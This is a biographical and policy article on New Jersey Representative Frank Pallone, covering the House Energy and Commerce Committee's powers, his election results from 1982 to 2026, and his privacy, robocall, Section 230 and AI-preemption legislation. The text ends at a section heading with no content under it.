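# Frank Pallone: New Jersey congressman and Energy and Commerce Committee leader

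## The Energy and Commerce Committee and what its leaders can do

Frank Pallone Jr. is a Democrat from Long Branch, New Jersey, who has sat in the US House of Representatives since 1988. He chaired its Energy and Commerce Committee from 2019 to 2023 and is now the ranking member, the leader of the minority party's members there.

Most of Pallone's influence over technology policy comes from the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees choose which bills to take up, rewrite them, and decide whether to recommend them to the full chamber. Energy and Commerce, which dates from 1795, describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress. Authorizing committees write the laws that set up programs and regulate industries, while the Appropriations Committee supplies the yearly money. At the start of 2025, Energy and Commerce had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats,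 with Brett Guthrie of Kentucky as chair. Democrats won the House in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Democrats take the House* (2026), so the chair's powers pass to them when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Subjects and agencies

House Rule X divides subjects among the standing committees. Its entry for Energy and Commerce, which appears at the start of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), has fifteen items. Nearly all of the committee's technology work falls under three of them: "Regulation of interstate and foreign communications", "Consumer affairs and consumer protection" and "Interstate and foreign commerce generally". The committee uses these older, broader phrases to cover the internet, privacy and artificial intelligence, which none of the fifteen items names.

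The subcommittees' jurisdictions are defined in more modern terms. In a resolution, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2017) gave its consumer protection subcommittee "privacy matters generally" and data security, and gave its communications subcommittee all electronic communications. A federal privacy bill such as the ADPPA, which Pallone sponsored in 2022, therefore falls under consumer protection. The consumer protection subcommittee has had four names since 2017. It was Consumer Protection and Commerce when Pallone was chair and is now Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. The other five current subcommittees are Communications and Technology, Energy, Environment, Health, and Oversight and Investigations. The majority party's members can redraw the subcommittees in each new Congress, and Democrats will have that choice in January.

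In technology, the committee mainly oversees three agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including by companies that break their own privacy promises. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and regulates telephone, cable and satellite companies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies and runs broadband grant programs. According to House Democrats' *Committee on Energy and Commerce*, the committee's jurisdiction covers five Cabinet-level departments and seven independent agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration.

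None of these agencies takes orders from the committee. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, distinguishes legislative jurisdiction (receiving bills and reporting them to the House) from oversight jurisdiction (reviewing how existing laws work, through hearings and investigations). The committee can propose changes to the statute an agency works under and question the agency's officials in public. After the midterms, Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that the change of control could reshape oversight of broadband, telecommunications and the FCC.

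Technology is a fairly small share of the committee's work. The Office of Rep. Frank Pallone's *Biography* summarizes the committee's subjects, starting with health care and ending with communications and technology, an order that fits a page mostly about health care and the New Jersey coast. Under Rule X the committee also handles public health, biomedical research, energy supply, the power grid and the nuclear industry, and it writes the laws on clean air and drinking water. Some of that older work now touches AI through data centers. In September 2026 the Environment subcommittee examined draft legislation meant to keep households from paying, through their water rates, for infrastructure that serves data centers.

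### From referral to the House floor

Two phrases in the committee's rules account for much of the difference between the chair and the ranking member. The chair makes some decisions "after consultation with" the ranking member, which only requires the chair to ask for the ranking member's view. Other decisions require the ranking member's "concurrence", or agreement. But if the decision is about notice for a meeting or extra time to question a witness, a majority vote of the committee can replace that concurrence, and the chair's party has the majority.

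The Speaker formally refers each new bill to every committee whose subjects it covers, though in practice the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the daily decisions. If a bill goes to several committees, the Speaker names one as the primary committee, and the others may act only on the parts within their own fields. When a referral is in doubt, members can argue their case to the Parliamentarian, and the chair and the ranking member are in roughly equal positions to do so.

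A bill goes to a subcommittee within two weeks of reaching the committee, unless the full committee acts first or votes to keep it. If more than one subcommittee has jurisdiction, the chair decides which ones get the bill and in what order. The ranking member has no part in that decision, although both leaders can vote in every subcommittee.

After that, the bill may well go no further. The committee's rules set no deadline for a subcommittee to take up a bill, and most bills in Congress die at this stage. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) describes a formal remedy. Three members can ask the chair in writing for a special meeting on a particular bill, and if the chair does not schedule one, a majority of the committee can call it. With 24 of the 54 seats, Democrats would have needed four Republicans to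 join them. A ranking member's own bills therefore tend not to advance unless someone in the majority also wants them.

Pallone has found such partners. In 2025 he joined Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the commerce subcommittee, on a bill to keep AM radio in new cars. *AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act of 2025* (2025), on govinfo, lists Bilirakis first and Pallone second, and gives the version that the committee reported to the House.

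The next step is usually a subcommittee hearing, where members question witnesses about a bill or a problem. The subcommittee's chair needs the approval of the full committee's chair to set the date, and must normally give a week's notice. The majority picks most of the witnesses. The ranking member of the full committee gets five minutes for an opening statement, even at subcommittee hearings. Members then question the witnesses for five minutes each, alternating between the parties. House rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of its members ask.

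The chair and ranking member differ most in their power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chair can issue one without a committee vote. The chair must first notify the ranking member and, where practicable, consult them 72 hours ahead, but doesn't need their consent. A ranking member can request documents from a technology company by letter, but the company can decline. The minority has its own staff and website, so it can investigate and publish its findings, but it can only use what people choose to tell it.

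The next step is the markup, a meeting at which the subcommittee or full committee amends a bill and votes on sending it forward. *House Committee Markups* (Koempel and Schneider, 2018) describes the job as selecting legislation, debating it, voting on amendments and reporting recommendations to the House. The chair selects the legislation by setting the agenda, and normally chooses the text the committee starts from. The bill as introduced is one of several options for that text, according to Co-Equal, a nonprofit that assists congressional staff. The choice matters because anyone who dislikes a provision in the starting text needs votes to remove it. Members must have a bill for three days before the committee considers it, but they need only 24 hours with a substitute, so a chair can hand out a rewritten bill one day before the markup.

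The ranking member has more options during a markup. The clerk reads the bill section by section, and members offer amendments to each section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2018). The ranking member can offer amendments, negotiate changes beforehand and organize the minority's votes. One-fifth of the members present can demand a recorded vote, and Democrats easily meet that threshold by themselves. Members may not vote by proxy, and the committee must publish each member's vote within 24 hours of the meeting's end. The minority usually loses these votes but often requests them to put every member present on record.

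A majority of the full committee's members must be present when it votes to report a bill. Even a bill with unanimous support can wait months for a place on the agenda. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the House referred one communications bill to the committee on February 26, 2025, and the Communications and Technology subcommittee received it the same day. The subcommittee marked it up almost nine months later, on November 18, and approved it by voice vote. The full committee took it up fifteen days after that and approved it 50–0.

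When a bill reaches the House floor, the chair designates the member who will manage it. According to GPO's *Committees*, a chapter of the House's procedural manual, the chair and the ranking member generally control the time for debate, and committee members get priority in offering amendments. But the majority party's leadership decides whether and when a bill comes up, and for contested bills the Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider. A bill that passes the House then goes to the Senate and the president, and neither committee leader has any formal power over them.

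### Preemption

Committee members who agree on what a technology bill should require can still disagree about what should happen to state laws on the same subject. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress often spells out preemption in the text of a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that courts can also infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states (field preemption), or when a state law makes it impossible to obey both state and federal law or obstructs Congress's goals (conflict preemption).

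The committee's consumer protection work includes car safety, where a federal rule can replace a state one. For example, the federal government sets performance standards for brakes. While such a standard is in force, a state may not impose a different one on carmakers for the same aspect of performance, so buyers get the protection of the federal rule in place of a state rule.

The other case is airlines, which Congress deregulated in 1978. It barred the states from regulating fares, routes and services, and did not want the federal government to set fares either. The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* quotes the law's purpose as "maximum reliance on competitive market forces". The Transportation Department kept some power over unfair practices by airlines. But in August 2022, 38 state attorneys general complained to Congress that the department was not protecting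 passengers adequately, and asked it to let the states enforce consumer law against airlines themselves.

The distinction matters for AI because people use the word preemption for both arrangements. The state AI law moratorium of 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. In June 2026, two members of the committee, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that mixes the two. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a three-year ban on state laws aimed at the development of AI models, and federal duties for large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, states could still regulate how people use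 AI within their borders, and the federal safety-plan requirement would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft looks like the car example for those companies, but it may be closer to the airline example for smaller developers, because the ban on state laws is broader than the federal requirement.

### AI belongs to several committees

Energy and Commerce has less control over AI than over telephones or product safety. When House leaders set up a temporary AI task force in 2024, they drew its 24 members from 20 committees, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, antitrust, civil liberties and criminal law, so bills on training models with copyrighted books or prosecuting people who make deepfakes go there. The Science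 Committee oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for AI. NIST is in the Commerce Department, as is the telecommunications agency that Energy and Commerce oversees. In June 2026 the Science Committee approved a package of AI bills, and its *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists voluntary NIST guidelines as part of the package.

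House Republican leaders acknowledged the division of authority among committees on March 20, 2026, the day the White House sent Congress its framework for AI legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and the chairs of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science signed a joint statement promising action, which the House Judiciary Committee published as *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Guthrie, the Energy and Commerce chair, could not have promised a national framework on behalf of his committee alone. The signatories said they looked forward to "working across the aisle", but no ranking member signed. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) predicted the same day that the plan would run into the disputes that had stalled Congress for years, including whether to preempt state laws.

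How sponsors write a bill affects which committee leads on it. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a bill for uniform national AI policy. It went to Science as the primary committee and to eleven others, with Energy and Commerce sixth on congress.wiki's list of additional committees. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 to put the most advanced AI models under federal oversight, went first to Energy and Commerce and otherwise only to Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its official summary refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", nearly the words of Rule X. The sponsors may have chosen that phrase deliberately, since four of the six sit on Energy and Commerce, but it also echoes Congress's constitutional power over commerce and appears in plenty of other bills.

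Under House precedent, a bill's referral guides later referrals of similar bills. Once a bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to it belong to the committee where it originated. The committee that produces the first general AI statute will therefore have a strong claim to jurisdiction over later amendments.

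## Offices and elections, from Long Branch to committee leadership

Pallone has held elected office continuously since 1982, on the Long Branch City Council, in the New Jersey Senate and then in the U.S. House. He became the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee in 2015, after 26 years in Congress and a close vote among House Democrats.

### Long Branch and the state Senate

Pallone grew up in Long Branch, a city on the Monmouth County shore, and still lives there. He earned a bachelor's degree from Middlebury College in Vermont in 1973, a master's in international relations from the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University in 1974, and a law degree from Rutgers University in 1978.

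The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Directory for the 110th Congress* (2007) lists Pallone's early jobs without dates. He worked as an attorney for the Marine Advisory Service and as an assistant professor in the Rutgers Sea Grant extension program, which shares university research on the coast with the people who live and work there. He was counsel to Monmouth County's protective services for the elderly and taught at Monmouth College. He continued to focus on the coast and older people in the state legislature, according to *Full Biography*, an archived House page from his 14th term.

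Pallone won a seat on the Long Branch City Council in 1982 and was re-elected in 1986. In 1983 he beat the Republican incumbent, Brian Kennedy, for a state Senate seat by 24,339 votes to 23,412. A third candidate took 508 votes, fewer than Pallone's margin of 927. Pallone joined the Senate in January 1984, though directories date his service from 1983. He stayed on the council until 1988, since New Jersey then let people hold both offices. In 1987 he won a second Senate term with 60% of the vote.

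### Two elections on one day

James Howard, the Democrat who represented the shore in Congress, died in March 1988. On November 8, New Jersey held both a special election for the last weeks of his term, which ran until January 3, 1989, and the regular election for the next two-year term. Pallone faced former state assemblyman Joseph Azzolina, a Republican, in both. He won the special election by 116,988 votes to 106,489 and the regular one by 117,024 to 107,479.

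Pallone never took the oath for the remainder of Howard's term. According to the official biography on Voteview's *PALLONE, Frank, Jr. (1951-)*, Congress had already adjourned, and it did not meet again until the new term began in January. Sources therefore disagree about when he joined the House. Voteview dates his service from 1989, while his official service runs from the day of the special election.

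Sources also disagree about how many terms Pallone has served. His first full term began in 1989 with the 101st Congress, and he has won every election since, so the 119th Congress, which began in 2025, is his 19th full term. The biography on his House office's website lists him in his 18th. That was correct until January 2025, and the office probably didn't update the page. The archived biography supports the higher count, because it lists his 14th full term as starting in January 2015, five Congresses before the current one.

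### Close races and a Senate bid

Pallone has won 20 regular House elections. These are his and his Republican opponents' results through 2024, as percentages of all votes for the office.

| Year | Republican | Pallone | Republican's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 (special) | Joseph Azzolina | 52.0 | 47.3 |
| 1988 | Joseph Azzolina | 51.6 | 47.4 |
| 1990 | Paul Kapalko | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 1992 | Joe Kyrillos | 52.3 | 44.6 |
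| 1994 | Mike Herson | 60.4 | 37.5 |
| 1996 | Steven Corodemus | 61.3 | 36.1 |
| 1998 | Mike Ferguson | 57.0 | 40.3 |
| 2000 | Brian Kennedy | 67.5 | 29.8 |
| 2002 | Ric Medrow | 66.5 | 30.9 |
| 2004 | Sylvester Fernandez | 66.9 | 30.8 |
| 2006 | Leigh-Ann Bellew | 68.6 | 30.3 |
| 2008 | Robert McLeod | 66.9 | 31.6 |
| 2010 | Anna Little | 54.7 | 43.7 |
| 2012 | Anna Little | 63.3 | 35.2 |
| 2014 | Anthony Wilkinson | 59.9 | 38.9 |
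| 2016 | Brent Sonnek-Schmelz | 63.7 | 34.9 |
| 2018 | Richard Pezzullo | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| 2020 | Christian Onuoha | 61.2 | 38.8 |
| 2022 | Susan Kiley | 57.5 | 41.0 |
| 2024 | Scott Fegler | 56.1 | 40.3 |

One published tally gives Pallone 76% of the vote in 1996, but the 61% in the table is much closer to his results in the elections before and after.

Pallone came closest to losing in 1990, his first election as an incumbent. About 68,000 fewer people voted than in 1988, three minor candidates together took 4.5% of the vote, and Pallone beat Kapalko by 4,170 votes without winning a majority.

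In March 1992 New Jersey adopted a congressional map that merged parts of Pallone's old 3rd District, in Monmouth and Ocean counties, with parts of two other districts. The resulting 6th District included much of Middlesex County, where he had never run for Congress. He beat state legislator Bob Smith in the Democratic primary, 54.6% to 36.6%, and state senator Kyrillos in the general election, 118,266 votes to 100,949. Some tables list the general election result as 54% to 46% because they leave out the seven minor candidates.

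In 2010, a very good year for Republicans, Little, a Republican and former mayor of Highlands on the Monmouth shore, held Pallone to a lead of about 16,500 votes. He lost Monmouth County for the first time. His winning margin came from the rest of the district, most of it in the Middlesex towns that the 1992 map had added. Little ran again in 2012 and lost by 28 points.

Pallone also wanted to be a senator. In 2002 party leaders offered him the nomination in place of Senator Robert Torricelli, and he turned it down. In 2005 he announced a campaign for Jon Corzine's Senate seat, but he dropped it in January 2006 and endorsed Bob Menendez.

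Pallone has run for the Senate once, in the 2013 special election to replace Frank Lautenberg, who died that June. He entered the Democratic primary against Cory Booker, the mayor of Newark, and ran on his record in the House. Lautenberg's family endorsed Pallone in July. Booker won the August primary with about 59% of the vote, followed by Pallone with about 20% and Rush Holt, another New Jersey congressman, with about 17%. Because the election fell in an odd-numbered year, Pallone did not have to give up his House seat to run.

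Pallone's margins have narrowed again since 2020, partly because his district has voted less Democratic. Inside Elections' *New Jersey 6th District* shows the Democratic share of the district's presidential vote falling from 58.4% in 2020 to 52% in 2024. Pallone got 56.1% in 2024, about four points more than his party's presidential candidate.

Vote totals are a poor guide to a member's influence on policy. Pallone's share of the vote fell 12 points in 2010, the year Congress passed the health care law he had helped write as a subcommittee chair. He also did worse in 2022, when he chaired the full committee, than in 2016, when he was in the minority. Margins depend on the district's boundaries, the opponent and the national mood. Few voters choose a representative based on legislative work such as a privacy bill.

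### From the Health Subcommittee to the top seat

Pallone rose on the Energy and Commerce Committee through health policy. According to the archived biography, he was the top Democrat on its Health Subcommittee from 2006 to 2014 and chaired it while Democrats held the House, including during the work on the Affordable Care Act. He had little comparable standing on technology, and the biography lists no technology or communications post for those years.

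The committee's top Democratic seat opened in 2014. John Dingell of Michigan and Henry Waxman of California, the two Democrats on the committee with more seniority than Pallone, both retired, which left him next in line. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat whose district included part of Silicon Valley, ran against him although she had less seniority.

House Democrats choose their committee leaders in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures* describes how each party's steering committee, made up of party leaders and elected members, nominates colleagues for committees. The full party caucus votes on the nominations before the House approves them by resolution. Party leaders have the most influence in the steering committee, but every Democrat has one vote in the caucus.

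Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader, campaigned hard for Eshoo, and the steering committee, which included many of her allies, recommended Eshoo by 30 votes to 19. Steny Hoyer, the second-ranking House Democrat, and the Congressional Black Caucus supported Pallone. The full House Democratic caucus then chose Pallone by 100 to 90 in a secret ballot.

The Black Caucus's main argument was seniority. For much of the last century Black members had few allies among party leaders, and their surest way to become chairs was to outlast everyone else on a committee. A leader who could pass over the next person in line in 2014 could later pass over a Black member. The same argument would have applied to any member in Pallone's position, so his win is better evidence of how House Democrats felt about seniority, and about Pelosi's choice, than of what they thought of his legislative skill.

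Pallone was the Energy and Commerce Committee's ranking member from January 2015 to January 2019, chaired it until January 2023, and has been ranking member since. Both changes happened because control of the House switched parties in the 2018 and 2022 elections. They greatly affected what he could do, but they weren't a judgment of his work. Long service gives a member time to learn the subjects and build a staff. Whether Pallone used those advantages to make policy depends on which bills he advanced and what other members changed in them.

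### The 2026 election and the coming chairmanship

In 2026, Pallone had more trouble with Democratic voters than with Republican ones. He won around two-thirds of the vote against two challengers in the June primary, which Fox (2026), in *How three Democratic incumbents fared in 2026's primary races*, called the biggest surprise among the state's House primaries. It was his weakest primary result since 1992, well below the 84% he won in 2024. He was never close to losing, and no New Jersey House member has lost renomination to a non-incumbent since 1958. But about a third of primary voters chose a little-known challenger, which suggests a fair amount of impatience with a member first elected in 1988.

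In November Pallone beat the Republican Hillary Herzig. The Associated Press called the race at 8:06 p.m., six minutes after the polls closed. CBS News' *Blue wave leaves just 1 New Jersey Republican in the House* (2026) reported that only one Republican had kept a House seat in the state.

The national result matters more for his committee. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, put the new Democratic majority at 250 or more of the House's 435 seats. The parties usually divide committee seats in about the same proportion as House seats. If Energy and Commerce stays at 54 members, Democrats would hold about 31 of its seats. The chair could then lose three Democrats on an otherwise party-line vote and still win.

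WGAU's *Time for term limits?* (2026), an Associated Press story from October, reported that Pallone intended to be the Energy and Commerce Committee's next chair or ranking member, depending on the election. He is the obvious choice by seniority and custom, and he has led the committee's Democrats for almost twelve years.

Those twelve years are also the main obstacle. House Republicans generally limit their committee leaders to three terms, or six years, and some Democrats want a similar rule. Pallone called term limits for chairs "very undemocratic" and said members should be free to vote for whomever they want. He also argued that limits encourage short-term thinking, because chairs who know when they must leave start looking for their next job in the private sector. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat who favors limits, said they make for "a more vibrant Congress"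 but acknowledged that few colleagues agreed with her.

The caucus has rejected term limits for committee leaders before, voting 138 to 63 against a six-year limit in December 2022, as Roll Call's *House Democrats reject committee term limit proposal* (2022) reported. The proposal would have counted years as chair and ranking member together, and required a waiver from the whole caucus to serve more than six. Pallone had by then served nearly eight years in the two roles.

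Support for seniority has since weakened. In June 2025 Democrats picked Robert Garcia of California, then in his second term, to lead their side of the Oversight Committee. Garcia won 33 steering committee votes, more than his three rivals combined, and then beat the 70-year-old Stephen Lynch in the full caucus, according to Axios' *Democrats' anti-seniority rebellion is just getting started* (2025). That seat was open, however, and removing a sitting leader who wants to stay is harder. Political Wire's *Black Caucus Rift Grows Over Seniority Rules* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that some members of the Black Caucus, whose support helped Pallone in 2014, now want generational change.

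A Democratic panel led by Mike Levin of California was due to review term limits for committee leaders on December 4, 2026, and make recommendations to the caucus, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026). A limit that counted past service, as the 2022 proposal did, would require Pallone to get a waiver or step aside. If it counted only service from January 2027, he could serve as chair for years.

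As of December 5, no public report indicated that House Democrats had voted on the Energy and Commerce chair. They had elected their party leaders in November. The Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz's *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee* (2026), dated December 2, named three co-chairs of the steering committee, which nominates committee leaders, and described that committee's work as still to begin. One of the three, Nanette Barragán of California, sits on Energy and Commerce with Pallone. Pallone is expected to become chair, but the caucus still has to vote and the House has to approve the result in January.

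## Bills and laws on privacy, technology and consumer protection

Pallone's bills are better evidence of his influence than his titles, but the laws he is best known for had many authors. His office credits him with "a key role in authoring and passing" the Affordable Care Act. He was one of several sponsors of the House's 2009 health care bill, but Congress enacted the Senate's text. His office also calls him a leader in the fight for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices. The House passed his 2019 bill to allow this, but in September 2021 a similar proposal failed in his own committee on a 29–29 tie because three Democrats voted no, and senators negotiated the version that became law. A bipartisan group of senators also wrote most of the 2021 infrastructure law. Pallone has a stronger claim to credit for the 2022 law that gave the Food and Drug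 Administration more power over cosmetics companies, since he first proposed such legislation more than a decade earlier. Congress passed that law as part of a yearly spending bill.

His part in the main technology bills is easier to identify.

| Year | Measure | Pallone's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Robocall law | Sponsored the House bill, negotiated the final text and moved it as chair | Became law |
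| 2021 | Bill on algorithmic recommendations | Sponsored it as chair | No committee vote |
| 2022 | ADPPA | Sponsored, negotiated and moved it as chair | Committee approved it 53–2; no House vote |
| 2024 | Ban on data sales to foreign adversaries | Sponsored it as ranking member | Became law in a larger package |
| 2024 | Proposal to end Section 230 | Wrote it with the Republican chair | Hearing only |
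| 2024 | American Privacy Rights Act | Backed the effort; others wrote the draft | Chair canceled the committee vote |
| 2026 | SECURE Data Act | Opposed it | Subcommittee hearing in June |
| 2026 | KIDS Act | Opposed it in committee, then negotiated a new version | House passed it 267–117 |

### Robocalls and Section 230

The 2019 robocall law is formally the Pallone-Thune TRACED Act. Pallone sponsored the House bill, which passed 429–3 that July, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, sponsored the Senate bill. The two merged their texts under Thune's bill number, and the House approved the result 417–3 in December. The law requires phone companies to verify, at no extra charge to customers, that a call comes from the number on the screen. This makes numbers harder to fake, but scammers can still call from real ones. The law also lets the FCC fine deliberate violators up to $10,000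 per call and gives the agency more time to pursue them.

Pallone has had less success with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. In October 2021 he and three other senior Democrats on the committee introduced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act. It would have removed this protection when a platform knowingly or recklessly made a personalized recommendation that materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. It exempted search results and platforms with fewer than five million monthly visitors. The bill created no new right to sue, so an injured person would still have needed an existing legal claim against the platform. Critics expected platforms to respond by recommending far fewer user posts, including harmless ones. The committee held a hearing that December, but Pallone, who as chair could have scheduled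 a markup, never did.

In May 2024, Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who then chaired the committee, proposed a draft bill to end Section 230 at the end of 2025. The draft included no replacement because they wanted the deadline to force technology companies to negotiate one. It got a hearing but went no further. When Pallone negotiated a children's safety bill two years later, he accepted a clause that leaves Section 230 unchanged.

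### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was Pallone's most ambitious technology bill as chairman. He introduced it in June 2022 with McMorris Rodgers, then the ranking member, and the leaders of the consumer protection subcommittee, Democrat Jan Schakowsky and Republican Gus Bilirakis. Pallone and McMorris Rodgers had negotiated the draft with Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

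American privacy rules rely heavily on notice and consent, in which a company describes its practices in a policy and treats using the service as agreement. The ADPPA would have limited the collection itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) explains that companies could have collected, used or transferred only the data reasonably necessary to provide the service a person had asked for, unless one of 17 permitted purposes applied. For example, a weather app could have used a phone's location for a forecast, but would have needed a permitted purpose to keep a history of the phone owner's movements. Companies would generally have needed a person's express consent before passing on sensitive data, which the bill defined in 16 categories.

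The bill would also have let people see, correct and delete the data a company held about them, and refuse targeted advertising or the transfer of their data to third parties. It would have banned targeted advertising to anyone a company knew to be under 17. Larger data brokers, which sell information they did not collect directly from the people it describes, would have had to register with the FTC, and a person could have told all registered brokers at once to stop collecting their data.

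The bill would have barred most companies from using personal data in ways that discriminated by race, gender, sexual orientation or other protected characteristics. The largest data holders would also have had to assess their algorithms for potential harms, describe what they were doing to reduce those harms, and send the assessments to the FTC. Because the companies would have written the assessments themselves, their effect would have depended largely on how closely the FTC read them.

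Earlier privacy bills had failed over whether people could sue companies for violations and whether federal law would replace state law. Democrats generally wanted to allow lawsuits, and Republicans wanted federal law to override state law. A 2021 draft by the committee's Republicans overrode state laws and did not allow private lawsuits. A bill by Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, allowed private lawsuits and overrode only weaker state laws.

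In the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), Pallone and McMorris Rodgers traded a right for individuals to sue for limits on state privacy laws. The FTC, state attorneys general and state privacy agencies would have been able to enforce the bill from the start. Two years after enactment, injured people could also have sued for damages, court orders and legal fees, after notifying the FTC or their state's attorney general and, in some cases, giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The bill would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions, including the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. It would have kept 16 categories of state law, such as general consumer protection and data breach notification, and a few specific laws, including Illinois' law on fingerprints and face scans.

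The committee approved the bill on July 20, 2022, by a vote of 53 to 2, with support from all 24 Republicans who voted (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). According to Curi's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel*, it was the first comprehensive privacy bill to pass a House committee. The two no votes came from California Democrats Nanette Barragán and Anna Eshoo, Pallone's rival for the top seat in 2014. Five other California Democrats voted yes.

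California's governor, attorney general and privacy agency objected to the preemption clause. The state already had a strong privacy law and an agency that could write new rules as technology changed. California's leaders wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Eshoo proposed an amendment at the markup to allow this, but the committee rejected it.

Supporters replied that the ADPPA was stronger than California's law in several ways. California's law let people sue over data breaches but not over most other privacy violations, and it relied more on people opting out. The ADPPA also preserved the right to sue over breaches and let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law. In August, 48 public interest groups urged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to advance the bill, calling it a "meaningful compromise". The supporters' argument was good on existing protections, especially for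 people in the 45 states without a comprehensive law. It did less to address California's concern about the future, because Congress rarely updates its privacy laws and the states would have lost much of their power to act in the meantime.

The subcommittee's chair had hoped for a House vote within a week of the markup. But Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said in September that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and she did not schedule a vote. The bill also faced resistance in the Senate, where Cantwell said it had "major enforcement holes" and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, joined her in asking for a broader ban on harmful uses of data. House leaders had little reason to spend time before the midterms on a bill that divided their party and might die in the Senate. LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) shows that the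 bill reached the calendar of measures ready for the House floor on December 30, four days before that Congress ended.

Pallone got the two parties on his committee to agree, but he could not then settle the dispute among Democrats. The agreement between the parties was a considerable achievement, and nobody on the committee has repeated it since.

### Privacy bills since 2022

The ADPPA would have made companies disclose whether they let China, Russia, Iran or North Korea access people's data. In March 2024 Pallone introduced a narrower bill with McMorris Rodgers that barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to those four countries or to companies they control. The committee approved it 50–0 and the House passed it 414–0. Congress then added it to the April 2024 foreign aid package, which also included the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.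 The FTC enforces the data law, which applies only to brokers. It does not cover companies that collect data directly from their own customers, and brokers can still sell to most other buyers.

That spring Congress also made another attempt at a general privacy law. In April, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers released a draft American Privacy Rights Act. The draft used parts of the ADPPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Pallone supported the effort and asked for stronger protections for children. A later version dropped the ban on discriminatory uses of data and the rules on algorithms, and civil rights groups turned against it. House Republican leaders also opposed the bill. In June, McMorris Rodgers canceled the committee's markup shortly before it was due to start.

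Republicans wrote the next bill without Democrats. Brett Guthrie, who became chair in 2025, set up a working group of nine Republicans, and John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the group's SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026) describes a bill that would let people see, correct and delete their data, require consent for sensitive information, and let people refuse targeted advertising. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and individuals could not sue. Guthrie and Joyce had voted for the ADPPA in 2022, when it allowed private lawsuits.

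The preemption clause is also broader. It would override state laws that "relate to" the bill's provisions, whereas the ADPPA would have overridden laws "covered by" its provisions. In a 1993 railroad case, the Supreme Court treated "covering" as a narrower term than "relating to". The bill would also affect more state laws, because more than 20 states now have comprehensive privacy laws, up from five in 2022. California's privacy agency opposes this bill too. According to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026), the agency argued that the bill would remove protections from more than 100 million Americans.

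Republicans said the bill summarized what the states had already agreed on. At a hearing on June 3, the head of Kentucky's Chamber of Commerce said that small and mid-sized businesses could not realistically follow a different legal strategy in every state. An opposing witness, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that many state laws were similar because technology companies had lobbied for the same weak model. StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026) reported that members split along party lines. Pallone said the bill "locks in the failed notice and consent status quo" and would leave many Americans with fewer protections than they have now.

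Pallone himself had sponsored a bill to override state privacy laws, so he cannot object to preemption in every case. In 2022 he accepted it in exchange for limits on data collection and a right to sue. The 2026 bill has weaker limits on data collection and does not include a right to sue.

### Children's online safety

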